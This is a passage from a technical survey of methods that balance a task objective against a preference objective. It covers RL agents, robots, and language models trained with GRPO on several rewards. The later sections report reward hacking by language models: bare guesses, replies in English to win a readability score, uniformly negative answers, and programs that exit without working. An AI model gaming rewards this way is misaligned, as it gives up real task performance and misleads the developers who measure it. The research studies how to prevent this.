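Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, return to the simple mixture and use it to make agents behave more ethically. Their agents play text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which each scene offers several actions and labels record which of them involve things like killing or deception. A classifier, a model trained to recognise one such behaviour, rates the available actions, and the ratings become a second set of probabilities. The agent then uses

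π(a) = (1 − α)P_task(a) + αP_classifier(a)

Here α is the weight of the classifier, not the temperature in residual Q-learning. The classifiers had an average accuracy of about 89% and transferred to games that weren't in their training data.

The table gives averages over ten games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other columns are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100. For the two steered agents, the figures for killing and deception each come from versions steered against that behaviour, and the overall figure is an average over all versions.

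| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |

Steering works on the behaviour it targets, particularly at α = 1, but the agent loses nearly half its points at α = 0.5. At α = 1 it plays no better than chance, because the task policy no longer influences its actions. The agent trained with a penalty for harmful actions kept 93% of the points and had almost as few violations overall as the agent steered at 0.5. The trained agent is clearly the better compromise between the two objectives, although steering, as Mujtaba and colleagues stress, needs no retraining and lets a user target one behaviour at a time.

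A classifier also rates one action at a time, without accounting for the choices that follow. Reducing one kind of harm sometimes increased another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because lying is often the alternative to killing in the games. The same technique can also undo earlier training. Reversing the classifiers on the agent trained with a penalty brought its rates of killing and deception back up close to those of the agent trained only on points.

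### Adjusting the actions of a frozen policy

Preference-based action representation learning (PbARL) leaves the task policy unchanged and adds a small network that slightly alters each action the policy chooses. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train this network on lists of ten actions that are likely under the task policy in a given state. One term in the training loss keeps the adjusted actions close to the originals, and another moves them towards the ranking given by a reward model trained on the user's comparisons. Further terms keep the network's internal representation regular and consistent with how the robot moves.

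They tested it on a simulated robot arm that feeds people, helps them drink and scratches an itch, with simulated users who were neutral, cautious or impatient. The main baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the learned preference reward alone. The results for the neutral user follow, with success rates first and preference rewards in brackets.

| Task | Original policy | Fine-tuning | PbARL |
|---|---|---|---|
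| Feeding | 92% (11.2) | 73% (45.6) | 88% (50.7) |
| Drinking | 79% (14.6) | 63% (41.2) | 74% (51.8) |
| Scratching | 71% (10.9) | 55% (43.3) | 67% (40.6) |

Across all three tasks and three types of user, PbARL lowered the success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 11 to 22. PbARL also earned more preference reward in eight of the nine cases. That reward comes from the same model that guided the training, so it is a less reliable measure of what users would think than the success rate is of how well the robot did its task.

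Eight people each gave 200 comparisons and then tried the feeding task with a real robot arm. They rated the fine-tuned robot as more personalised than the original but no more satisfying, apparently because it sometimes failed to bring the spoon close enough to the mouth. PbARL scored significantly higher than the other two on both personalisation and satisfaction.

The balance is still fixed in advance. Training weighted the users' preferences at 1.5 for feeding and drinking and 1 for scratching, and weighted staying close to the original actions at 1 for all three. These users also cared mostly about how the arm moved, such as its speed and force, and meeting those preferences rarely requires the arm to delay the task.

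## Adjusting the balance while the agent acts

The statically fused agent kept returning to the preferred region because its two temperatures never changed. One remedy is to weaken the preference after the agent has followed it for a while and strengthen it if the agent has neglected it. The balance can also depend on the agent's state, giving the preference the most weight in states where it is most important.

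### Dynamic policy fusion step by step

Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024), in *Personalisation via Dynamic Policy Fusion*, another version of the paper that tested static fusion, use the same two policies and the same geometric mean as before. Only the preference policy's temperature, T_pref, changes during an episode. At each step:

1. The task network supplies a Q-value, Q, for every available action. The LSTM trained on the person's scores supplies a second value, Q′.
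2. The agent fuses the two policies and takes the action with the highest fused probability.
3. For every action, the program computes a *human-induced reward*, which is the action's Q′ minus the Q′ of the action taken one step earlier.
4. The program subtracts the mean of these rewards from the reward of the chosen action, and adds the result to a running total, g.
5. The total sets the temperature for the next step.

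The formula for the temperature is

T_pref = max(T_min, T_max / (1 + e^(−(g − η))))

The fraction is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to T_max as the total g increases. It reaches half of T_max when g equals the threshold η. When the agent has followed the preference a lot, g is high, so the temperature rises and the preference policy becomes less decisive. The published algorithm also multiplies g − η by a slope, which sets how abruptly the temperature changes. The examples below use a slope of 1.

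On the navigation map, T_task was 0.4, T_min was 1 and T_max was 10. Since the ratio T_task/T_pref acts as a preference weight, the formula amounts to a rule for changing λ:

| g − η | T_pref | Implied preference weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 or lower | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| −1 | 2.69 | 0.149 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 7.31 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 0.042 |
| Very high | 10.00 | 0.040 |

The weight can rise to five times its value at the threshold but fall only to half of it, so these settings let the method strengthen a neglected preference more than it can weaken a dominant one.

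### What the running total measures

Suppose the agent is at (4,0), directly below the checkpoint at (4,1), and the preference values are the same as in the static example. Moving up has a Q′ of 5.26, and moving left or right has a Q′ of 4.26. The previous move had a Q′ of 4.74, so the human-induced rewards are 0.53 for moving up and −0.47 for moving left or right. Their mean is −0.14. Once this mean is subtracted from each reward, moving up adds 0.67 to the total and moving right subtracts 0.33.

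The 4.74 has no effect on these results because it is part of every reward and of their mean, so it cancels. This leaves the chosen action's Q′ minus the average Q′ in that state. The total therefore measures how closely the agent has followed the preference policy, not how often it has visited the checkpoint. It can rise while the agent is still on its way to the checkpoint and fall again as soon as the agent heads for the goal.

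The subtraction lets the same formula handle preferences for visiting a region and for avoiding one. If a person only gives negative scores, for entering a bad region, the rewards without the subtraction would mostly be zero or negative, and the total would rarely pass the threshold. With the subtraction, each state always has some actions that count as better than average and others that count as worse, unless the preference rates them all the same.

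### The checkpoint grid with a moving weight

With a fixed weight of 0.08, the fused agent on the grid walked up to the goal and hovered beside it forever. Dynamic fusion with η = 0 starts from the same weight. Walking along the bottom row towards the checkpoint also follows the preference, so by the time the agent reaches (4,0), the total has risen to 0.81 and the weight has fallen to 0.058. This weight is too low to make the agent take a detour, so it walks past the checkpoint.

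The total then falls, because each step towards the goal is also a step away from the checkpoint. In the cell next to the goal, the weight is back up to 0.117 and the agent steps away. That step raises the total by 1.28, and returning lowers it by only 0.54. After three trips back and forth, the weight is below 0.050 and the agent enters the goal on its fourteenth move, without ever having visited the checkpoint.

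A higher threshold keeps the preference strong for longer. The results below assume that the agent stays in the bottom row whenever two moves are equally good.

| Setting | Checkpoint visits | Moves to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.08 | 0 | Never arrives |
| Dynamic, η = 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Dynamic, η = 1.9 | 1 | 20 |
| Dynamic, η = 2.5 | 2 | 22 |

The third row is an improvement because no fixed weight on the task and preference rewards could make a single visit the only best plan on this grid. The result holds for thresholds between about 1.71 and 2.00. Just above 2.00, the agent turns back on its way to the goal and makes a second visit. Even within the range, the agent takes twice as long as necessary because it spends ten moves lingering beside the goal.

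The range also depends on the scale of the person's scores. If the scores doubled, so would every Q′, and the agent would enter the goal only at a weight below 0.025. With T_max at 10, the weight never falls below 0.04, so the agent would hover forever at any threshold. To prevent this, a designer would have to raise T_max above 16. Dynamic fusion therefore can't guarantee that an agent finishes unless its lowest possible weight is low enough for the task objective to outweigh the person's preferences.

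### Results on the map, the motorway and in Pong

Palattuparambil and colleagues compared dynamic fusion with agents that followed only the task or only the preference. Each cell below shows the time spent in the region that the preference concerns, in steps or as a share of the episode, followed by the task score.

| Test | Task only | Preference only | Dynamic fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, visit a region | 0.085; 1.000 | 6.546; 0.006 | 1.459; 1.000 |
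| Map, visit one region and avoid another | 0.050; 1.000 | 2.790; 0.007 | 0.268; 1.000 |
| Motorway, prefer the third lane | 10.90; 40.25 | 31.84; 28.45 | 29.91; 39.27 |
| Motorway, avoid the first lane | 10.59; 39.59 | 0.00; 18.43 | 0.19; 38.80 |
| Pong, prefer certain paddle positions | 8.0%; 0.57 | 90.0%; 0.00 | 55.6%; 0.48 |

For the mixed preference, the table shows only the region to visit. The dynamic agent never entered the region it was supposed to avoid.

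The motorway results are the most convincing. The agent spent nearly three times as long in the third lane as the task-only agent, lost about 2% of its score and crashed no more often. The preference-only agent spent slightly longer in the lane but crashed in 30% of episodes.

On the map, the dynamic agent reached its target in every episode, whereas the static agent with a preference for visiting a region did so in 60%. The static agent stayed at a temperature of 5, where the dynamic agent started, so the improvement must come from changing the temperature during the episode. However, the motorway and Pong tests did not include static fusion, so they don't show whether a well-chosen fixed temperature would have done just as well.

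The average of 1.459 steps in the preferred region also doesn't show how many episodes included a visit. For the mixed preference, the agent averaged 0.268 steps per episode in the region, so it visited the region in at most 27% of episodes. In the other 73% or more, the task dominated, and the agent went to its target without doing what the person asked. The perfect score doesn't reflect this. The static agent spent more time in the region but sometimes missed its target.

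The Pong score also needs careful interpretation. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a game that reaches the limit of 1,000 steps as 0.5. An agent that kept every game going until the limit would score 0.5, slightly more than the dynamic agent's 0.48. The task-only agent scored 0.57, so there was little task performance to lose.

### The threshold and the maximum temperature

The paper makes an error in reporting the motorway results. The caption of the main table gives η as 0, but the table's dynamic results exactly match the rows for η = 2 in a separate table on the effect of the threshold. In that second table, the results for η = 0 are 25.14 steps in the third lane and a score of 40.02. The time in the lane is still more than twice the task-only agent's, so the main finding still holds, but a designer who copied the stated settings should expect the weaker result.

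The motorway tests used T_task = 0.6, T_min = 0.3 and T_max = 5, so the agent started with a preference weight of 0.24 when η was 0 and about 1.0 when η was 2.

Palattuparambil and colleagues report that the preference grows stronger as η rises. Only the mixed preference shows this with each increase in η, with time in the liked lane rising from 21.52 to 23.96 and then 25.21 steps. For the driver who dislikes the first lane, time there was 0.28 steps at η = 0, 0.35 at η = 1 and 0.19 at η = 2. Those differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

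Raising T_max weakens the preference. As T_max rose from 10 to 35 in the mixed motorway test, time in the disliked lane increased from 2.02 to 5.32 steps. Time in the liked lane fell from 19.21 steps to 9.53 at a T_max of 25, then rose to 14.36 at 35. With this method, the designer no longer has to search for one fixed weight, but has to choose a threshold, two temperature limits and the task temperature. The researchers chose all these settings by trial and error.

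The scores for the 2,000 trajectories again came from a program that made no mistakes. The method also assumes a fixed preference. It works only when the agent has a limited list of actions, because it runs the LSTM on every action at every step and averages the results, which is impossible if an action can be any amount of steering or force.

### A preference that matters only in some states

For robots with continuous movements, Mo and colleagues adjust the balance during training. When their robot arm makes a bad move, a person takes over, and the program stores both the person's action and the robot's proposed action. A *gate*, β(s), then sets how strongly this correction influences the policy in state s. The gate is a neural network with an output between 0 and 1.

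The gate's target depends on the estimated task value of the two options:

β_target = 1 / (1 + e^(−A)), where A = Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action)

If the person's action has a Q-value of 0.8 and the robot's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. As the robot improves, its own action may become better than the person's, and the target then falls below 0.5. A second training term pulls the gate towards zero in states from the robot's ordinary experience, where the person may not have corrected the robot.

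The policy update has two parts. One part increases the expected task reward. The other, multiplied by the gate, moves the robot's action closer to the person's and away from the rejected one. In tests on the bell-pressing task, the researchers removed or changed parts of this method:

| Version | Success | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No task objective in the policy update | 34% | 7.05 |
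| Fixed coefficient of 0.5 | 76% | 2.40 |
| Gate with a constant target of 0.5 | 100% | 3.05 |
| Full method | 100% | 2.44 |

The first row shows the result of using the preference without a task objective. Comparing the second and fourth rows supports varying the balance by state, especially since the full method's gate also averaged close to 0.5. The gate was high near the bell and lower elsewhere.

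The version in the third row ignored the estimated values of the two actions, yet it succeeded every time. Its gate could still vary between states, because the second training term lowered it in states the robot often handled alone. This variation seems to account for the higher success rate, while the value-based target mainly made the robot faster.

If the task reward is only 0 or 1, and we ignore the bonus for randomness that the method adds to its Q-values, A should stay roughly between −1 and 1. The target then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. So a correction that has become worse than the robot's own action still has some influence, unless the second term removes it.

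These comparisons used the easiest of three tasks. The full method succeeded in 70% of trials at pushing a ball, compared with 46% for the next best method. It succeeded in 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 66% for SiLRI, the algorithm from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* with a separate multiplier for each state. The gap widened when the person's interventions moved the robot away from danger but not towards the goal. Mo and colleagues' method fell to 52% and SiLRI to 30%, probably because SiLRI relies more on imitating the person's exact actions.

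SiLRI's tests also support varying the balance. On a bin-closing task, a version with a constant multiplier of 0.5 learned quickly and could finish without help after 10 minutes, but its performance later dropped as the person added more imperfect corrections. The constant multiplier helped while the robot was less skilled than the person, but became harmful once the robot could have done better alone.

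A single weight per state can still be too coarse. Someone helping a robot insert a plug may always correct its height in the same way but vary in how they move it sideways. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) predicts how consistent a person's corrections are in each dimension of the movement. When it limits the robot's deviation, it divides the squared difference in each dimension by the predicted variance. A difference of 2 mm counts as 4 where corrections typically vary by 1 mm, but as 0.25 where they vary by 4 mm.

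On four tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, compared with 57.5% for RLT, an earlier method that also learns from human corrections. The two methods differ in other ways, so the separate dimensions may account for only part of the gain.

### Letting the robot's tilt set the weight

The weight need not come from a neural network. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled robot that has to stay upright while it drives around obstacles to a goal. Neither objective here is a personal preference, but the conflict is similar, because the same wheels serve both. Their reward is

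β × balance reward + (1 − β) × navigation reward + safety terms

where β is the robot's tilt divided by 90 degrees. At a tilt of 9 degrees, balance has a weight of 0.1, and at 45 degrees the two objectives count equally.

| Method | Success, fixed course | Success, hardest random courses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0% | 0% |
| Weight chosen by the agent | 0% | 0% |
| Weight chosen by the agent, with a limit based on tilt | 57% | 74% |
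| Two separate policies, fixed blend | 39% | 0% |
| Weight set by tilt | 98% | 95% |

With fixed weights, the robot either fell over or stood still until time ran out. Standing still is a positive circuit because an upright robot earns a balance reward close to 1 at every step. The tilt formula removes most of this incentive by giving balance almost no weight when the robot is upright. An agent that chooses its own weight can instead give balance a high weight while it stands still. This may be why that version always ran out of time, although Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

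The same robot design reached its goal in 95% of trials on real hardware. But tilt works as a signal because it directly shows which objective is urgent, whereas an agent's position on the checkpoint grid doesn't show whether it still needs to make its visit.

A weight that depends only on the agent's cell therefore doesn't solve the checkpoint problem. The agent earns the preference reward in one cell, so only the weight for entering that cell matters. That weight is the same on every visit, so it is equivalent to a fixed λ.

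### Changing the weights over time

Some tasks need a different balance at different stages. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a two-legged robot to copy recorded human movements, using seven reward terms for things like posture, speed and smoothness. The weights of these terms are an input to the policy. Training used new random weights for every episode, so the policy learned to act under many different balances. An operator can then change the weights while the robot is moving.

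The researchers found that the weights had to change during a double pirouette. The robot needed a high weight on speed at first, to build up rotation, and a high weight on smoothness at the end, to come out of the spin. Finding these settings on the real robot took about a day, compared with five days to train the policy once.

They also trained a second policy to choose the weights automatically for a simulated humanoid. This reduced the average error in joint angles from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees. Better fixed weights might have closed some of this modest gap.

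Since the low-level policy has learned what to do under each balance, changing the weights gives it a complete new plan, whereas dynamic fusion only reweights two existing plans. On the checkpoint grid, a policy trained this way would still circle if the checkpoint's weight stayed high, but an operator could set that weight to zero after the first visit to send the agent to the goal.

### When a running total can replace a flag

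A running total suits a preference about amounts, such as spending as much time as possible in the third lane. If traffic keeps the car out of the lane for a while, the total falls and the preference becomes stronger again. A flag that only recorded whether the car had ever been in the lane would be of little use.

The ability to switch back is a disadvantage when the agent needs to visit the checkpoint only once, because the total falls as the agent walks to the goal, as if the visit were wearing off. A simpler rule, which counts visits directly and sets the preference weight to zero after the first, works better on the grid. If the hidden weight is fixed at any value above 0.1385 until that visit, the fused agent enters the checkpoint on its fifth move and reaches the goal on its tenth.

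This rule is a flag outside the two policies, and it needs no retraining. But neither policy can account for the switch. The preference policy's values are still based on circling the checkpoint forever, so the weight no longer shows how much delay one visit is worth. With the checkpoint at (4,2), the agent would make the detour at any weight above 0.154. An agent trained with the flag in its state would do so only above 0.279, where one visit is worth more than the delay.

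*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a quantity called *stock* to the state. Stock reflects the rewards an agent has accumulated so far, so the agent can consider past rewards when it plans. In dynamic fusion, the running total affects the temperature, but neither set of Q-values depends on it.

Long episodes can also make the balance slow to respond, because the total has no upper or lower limit, while the temperature barely changes once the total is more than about 3 above the threshold. If the LSTM overrates the agent's actions by 0.05 per step, a 1,000-step game of Pong adds 50 to the total, and the preference stays at its weakest however much the agent neglects it. Even without errors, an agent that has built up a large total must go against the preference for a long time before the balance changes. Limiting the total or letting old contributions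 fade would reduce this delay.

A running total of rewards also requires a reward signal after training, even if the agent has stopped learning, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. That signal may be missing if, for example, a robot learned with cameras and motion sensors that its eventual users don't have. Dynamic fusion uses the LSTM's predictions instead of a person or special sensors, but such a substitute can mislead the agent.

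In their example, an agent tries to maximize the lower of its point totals on two objectives. Its first move gives 4 points to one objective, chosen at random, and its second lets it give 4 points to either. If it can see the first reward, it gives the next 4 points to the other objective and always ends with 4 for each. If it instead relies on a learned reward model, which predicts the average of 2 points for each objective, it has to guess. Half the time one objective ends with nothing, so the lower total averages 2.

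A safer first move would always have earned 3 points for each objective. This is the better choice for an agent that can't see its actual rewards, but an agent trained with them would never learn to make it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the reward model during training as well if the real rewards won't be available later. A checkpoint flag avoids the issue, because the agent only has to recognise that it has reached the checkpoint.

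## The same failure in language models trained on several rewards

When developers train a language model on maths problems, the model usually writes a whole answer and gets one score for it, so it can't collect a preference reward repeatedly, as the agent on the grid could by circling. One objective can still dominate training because its reward varies more than the other's or is easier to earn.

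### Group-relative training

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, for example eight, and a program scores them. The *advantage* of an answer is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

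Developers who train a model on several rewards usually add the rewards together and calculate the advantages from the totals. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, and each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 1 if it is short.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solution, right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Worked solution, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 |
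| Quick guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Another quick guess, wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

Training reinforces each wrong guess as strongly as the correct solution. The two worked solutions have an average advantage of −0.58, so the model becomes less likely to work through problems.

### When one reward varies more than the other

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how much each reward influences the advantage. The advantage is just the total reward, shifted and rescaled, so it has the same correlation with each reward as the total does. For very large groups, the correlation with reward i is

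(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this simplifies to σᵢ/σ. With two such rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost completely determines what the model learns.

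This gets worse when the rewards conflict. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, the first reward's correlation with the advantage becomes (1 − 1.5)/4.80 = −0.10. Training then tends to favour answers that score slightly worse on that reward.

Ichihara and colleagues found that one reward dominated when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measured translation accuracy, and another, jReadability, measured how easy the Japanese was to read. A small Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, it replied with a simpler sentence in English. The English sentence scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation from a model trained with the researchers' own method scored 0.40 and 0.69.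 Replying in English therefore gained 0.59 in readability and lost only 0.12 in accuracy.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. With K uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the sum, whatever its original scale. For two rewards, this is 0.71. In the example where the two rewards have a correlation of −0.3 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.59 with the sum.

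The table shows average scores for the Llama model on a standard translation test. For the last column, another language model compared each system's translations with the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

A similar problem appeared in translation into Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, didn't help, with 70.7% of outputs not in Chinese.

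The readability score was partly at fault, and a designer could fix it. When the researchers added a large penalty for output that wasn't in Chinese, the share of such output fell to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the two methods produced translations of similar quality. In another test, they used older data to fix the scale of each reward in advance, which also kept one reward from dominating training. Having a sensible scale seems to matter more than how it is set.

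Balancing two rewards doesn't guarantee that a model improves on either one. In a test of following instructions, one reward model tended to give long answers higher scores, while another reward was based on a set length. A Qwen model trained with MO-GRPO went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. Ichihara and colleagues think the trained model should stay close to the original when two important rewards conflict.

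Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend separate normalisation for a different reason, which is that adding rewards first throws information away. Suppose a model writes two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. The totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. In all three cases GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. Earning both rewards when the other answer earns neither therefore counts no more than earning one. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation than the four-answer table above, which changes all the advantages in a group by the same factor.)

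GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The pair with totals of 0 and 2 now gets −1.4142 and 1.4142, while the pair with 0 and 1 keeps its old values. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO gives a finer signal than GRPO but doesn't set which reward matters more. If one answer is correct but long and the other is short but wrong, the two normalised rewards cancel, and both answers get an advantage of zero, as they do under GRPO.

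Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows their accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of answers that exceeded the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
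| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO was better than GRPO on both measures for every model, but all three models still lost accuracy on this test. During training, the smallest model learned the length reward first under either method's normalisation. It reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did.

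### A model with an easy reward and a hard one

Answering correctly takes more skill than answering briefly, which takes none. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference using a simplified model with three possible responses to a prompt. *Blank* earns nothing, *Guess* is always short and occasionally correct, and *Solve* is an attempt to work the problem out.

| Response | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
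|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guess | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Solve | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

The number η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ is the chance of solving the problem when the answer isn't both correct and short, so ρ is low for hard problems.

A rule for combining the rewards is *symmetric* if swapping their values doesn't change the total. Under such a rule, a correct long answer and a wrong short one get the same total, m. An answer that earns neither reward gets a lower total, b, and an answer that earns both gets h, which is at least m. For example, adding the rewards with equal weights gives b = 0, m = 1 and h = 2.

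Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO with any such rule ends in a model that always guesses, wherever it starts. The main steps are:

1. *Guessing earns more.* With probability η, guessing and solving both get h. Otherwise guessing gets m for certain, while solving gets m if it succeeds and b if it fails. On average guessing is ahead by (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(m − b), which is positive.

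2. *Normalisation keeps guessing ahead.* Whatever the other answers in the group earned, raising one answer's reward never lowers its own advantage. Guessing does at least as well as solving in every case in step 1, and better when solving fails, so it has the higher average advantage. Blank has the lowest.

3. *Blank disappears.* The advantages in a group add up to zero. The average advantages of the three responses, each multiplied by how often the model gives that response, therefore add up to zero too. The highest must be positive and the lowest negative, so guessing gains on blank at every update.

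4. *Solving disappears.* Once blank is gone, the weighted advantages of guessing and solving add up to zero. Guessing has the higher one, so it is positive and solving's is negative. The model moves from solving to guessing until only guessing is left.

The full proof also shows that the process can't stall before it gets there.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, solving gives a correct answer 91% of the time, and guessing does so 10% of the time. But under the sum of the two rewards, guessing earns 1.10 on average and solving earns 1.01. If the model starts by solving 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time, solving becomes more common at first, because the model tries it more often and so gets more updates that favour it. A developer who checked accuracy during this early period would see it rising. Guessing then becomes more common, until the model guesses 99% of the time after about 10,000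 updates.

The theorem describes the average update over unlimited training, and the takeover can be very slow. In one of the paper's examples, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it takes about a million updates, so a short training run might end long before that.

Whether guessing is bad depends on what the developer values. If a correct answer is worth w₁ and a short one is worth w₂, solving is better whenever ρw₁ > w₂. At ρ = 0.9, solving is better for any developer who values correctness at least 12% more than brevity.

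### Bare guesses, negative answers and programs that do nothing

Li and colleagues then trained real models on difficult maths problems, with a brevity reward of 1 for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after 500 training steps. Pass@4 is the share of test problems the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Average length (tokens) |
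|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Equal sum, normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating (TAG) | 0.581 | 175 |

Under the three ungated combinations, the models learned to answer without showing any working. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the equal sum answered 1 instead of 4. Such guesses still did better than the untrained model's answers, probably because those often ran into the 512-token limit.

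A constraint requiring at least half the answers to be short failed in the same way. It was enforced by a multiplier that rose or fell as needed. Once the model met the constraint, the multiplier dropped to zero within about 20 updates, and training continued on correctness alone. The model kept giving nine-token answers and ended with a pass@4 of 0.222. By then it presumably wrote so few worked solutions that training had nothing to reinforce.

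Another test used a deliberately flawed preference reward that gave 1 for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. With an equally weighted sum of the rewards, all of Qwen3-4B's answers became negative and its pass@4 fell to 0.041.

Programming tasks produced similar results. When a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds was added to the reward for correctness, the model wrote fast but incorrect programs, and pass@4 fell from 0.593 to 0.350. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, most of its programs exited immediately without doing anything.

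### Why a small weight may only delay the takeover

The obvious remedy is to give brevity a small weight, w. But GRPO can cancel it. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight answers in a group are wrong, and two of them are short. The short answers earn w and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25w and the standard deviation is 0.433w, so each short answer has an advantage of

(w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

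The result is the same for w = 0.5 and w = 0.001. The weight matters only if correctness also varies within the group.

Hard problems produce many groups with no correct answer. In simulations of the three-response model with η = 0 and ρ of 0.2 or less, guessing took over at every weight Li and colleagues tried, down to a thousandth of the weight on correctness. For easier problems, with ρ of 0.75 or more, any weight below the weight on correctness was safe. Training sets usually contain both hard and easy problems, so there may be no single safe weight.

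The experiments mostly support this. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers tested weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the flawed reward. Lower weights delayed its takeover, but nearly all answers ended up negative in every run. Qwen3-4B was an exception. With a weight of 0.1 on negative answers, its pass@4 was still 0.616 at the end of training, although the same weight on brevity led to bare guesses.

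Other work has found the same cancellation. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that the weight of a secondary reward nearly disappears from the advantage when the answers in a group all agree. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies models that act over many steps and receive a small reward at each step, intended to help them learn. When every attempt in a group failed, normalisation amplified tiny differences in this reward into advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9.

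Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would restore the effect of the weight. In the three-response model, solving then wins whenever the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is less than ρ. Li and colleagues trained real models this way only with equal weights, and the training failed, so their experiments don't show how well a small weight would work without the division.

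### Rewarding the preference only after success

*Gating* gives the preference reward only to answers that succeed at the task. Liu and colleagues use a gated length reward, which is 1 if the answer is both short enough and correct, and add it to the correctness reward. TAG, the method of Li and colleagues, uses

R_TAG = R_task × (1 + λR_pref) / (1 + λ)

| Answer | Equal sum | Only if both | Gated length + correctness | TAG, λ = 1 |
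|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, short | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns differ only by a factor of two, which GRPO's normalisation removes, so with these settings each answer gets the same advantage under either gate. Liu and colleagues go further by normalising the two rewards separately.

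The "only if both" column shows why success at the task must also be rewarded by itself. That rule gives no reward for a wrong short answer or a correct long one. In the brevity test, training under it also ended in nine-token guesses, with a pass@4 of 0.219.

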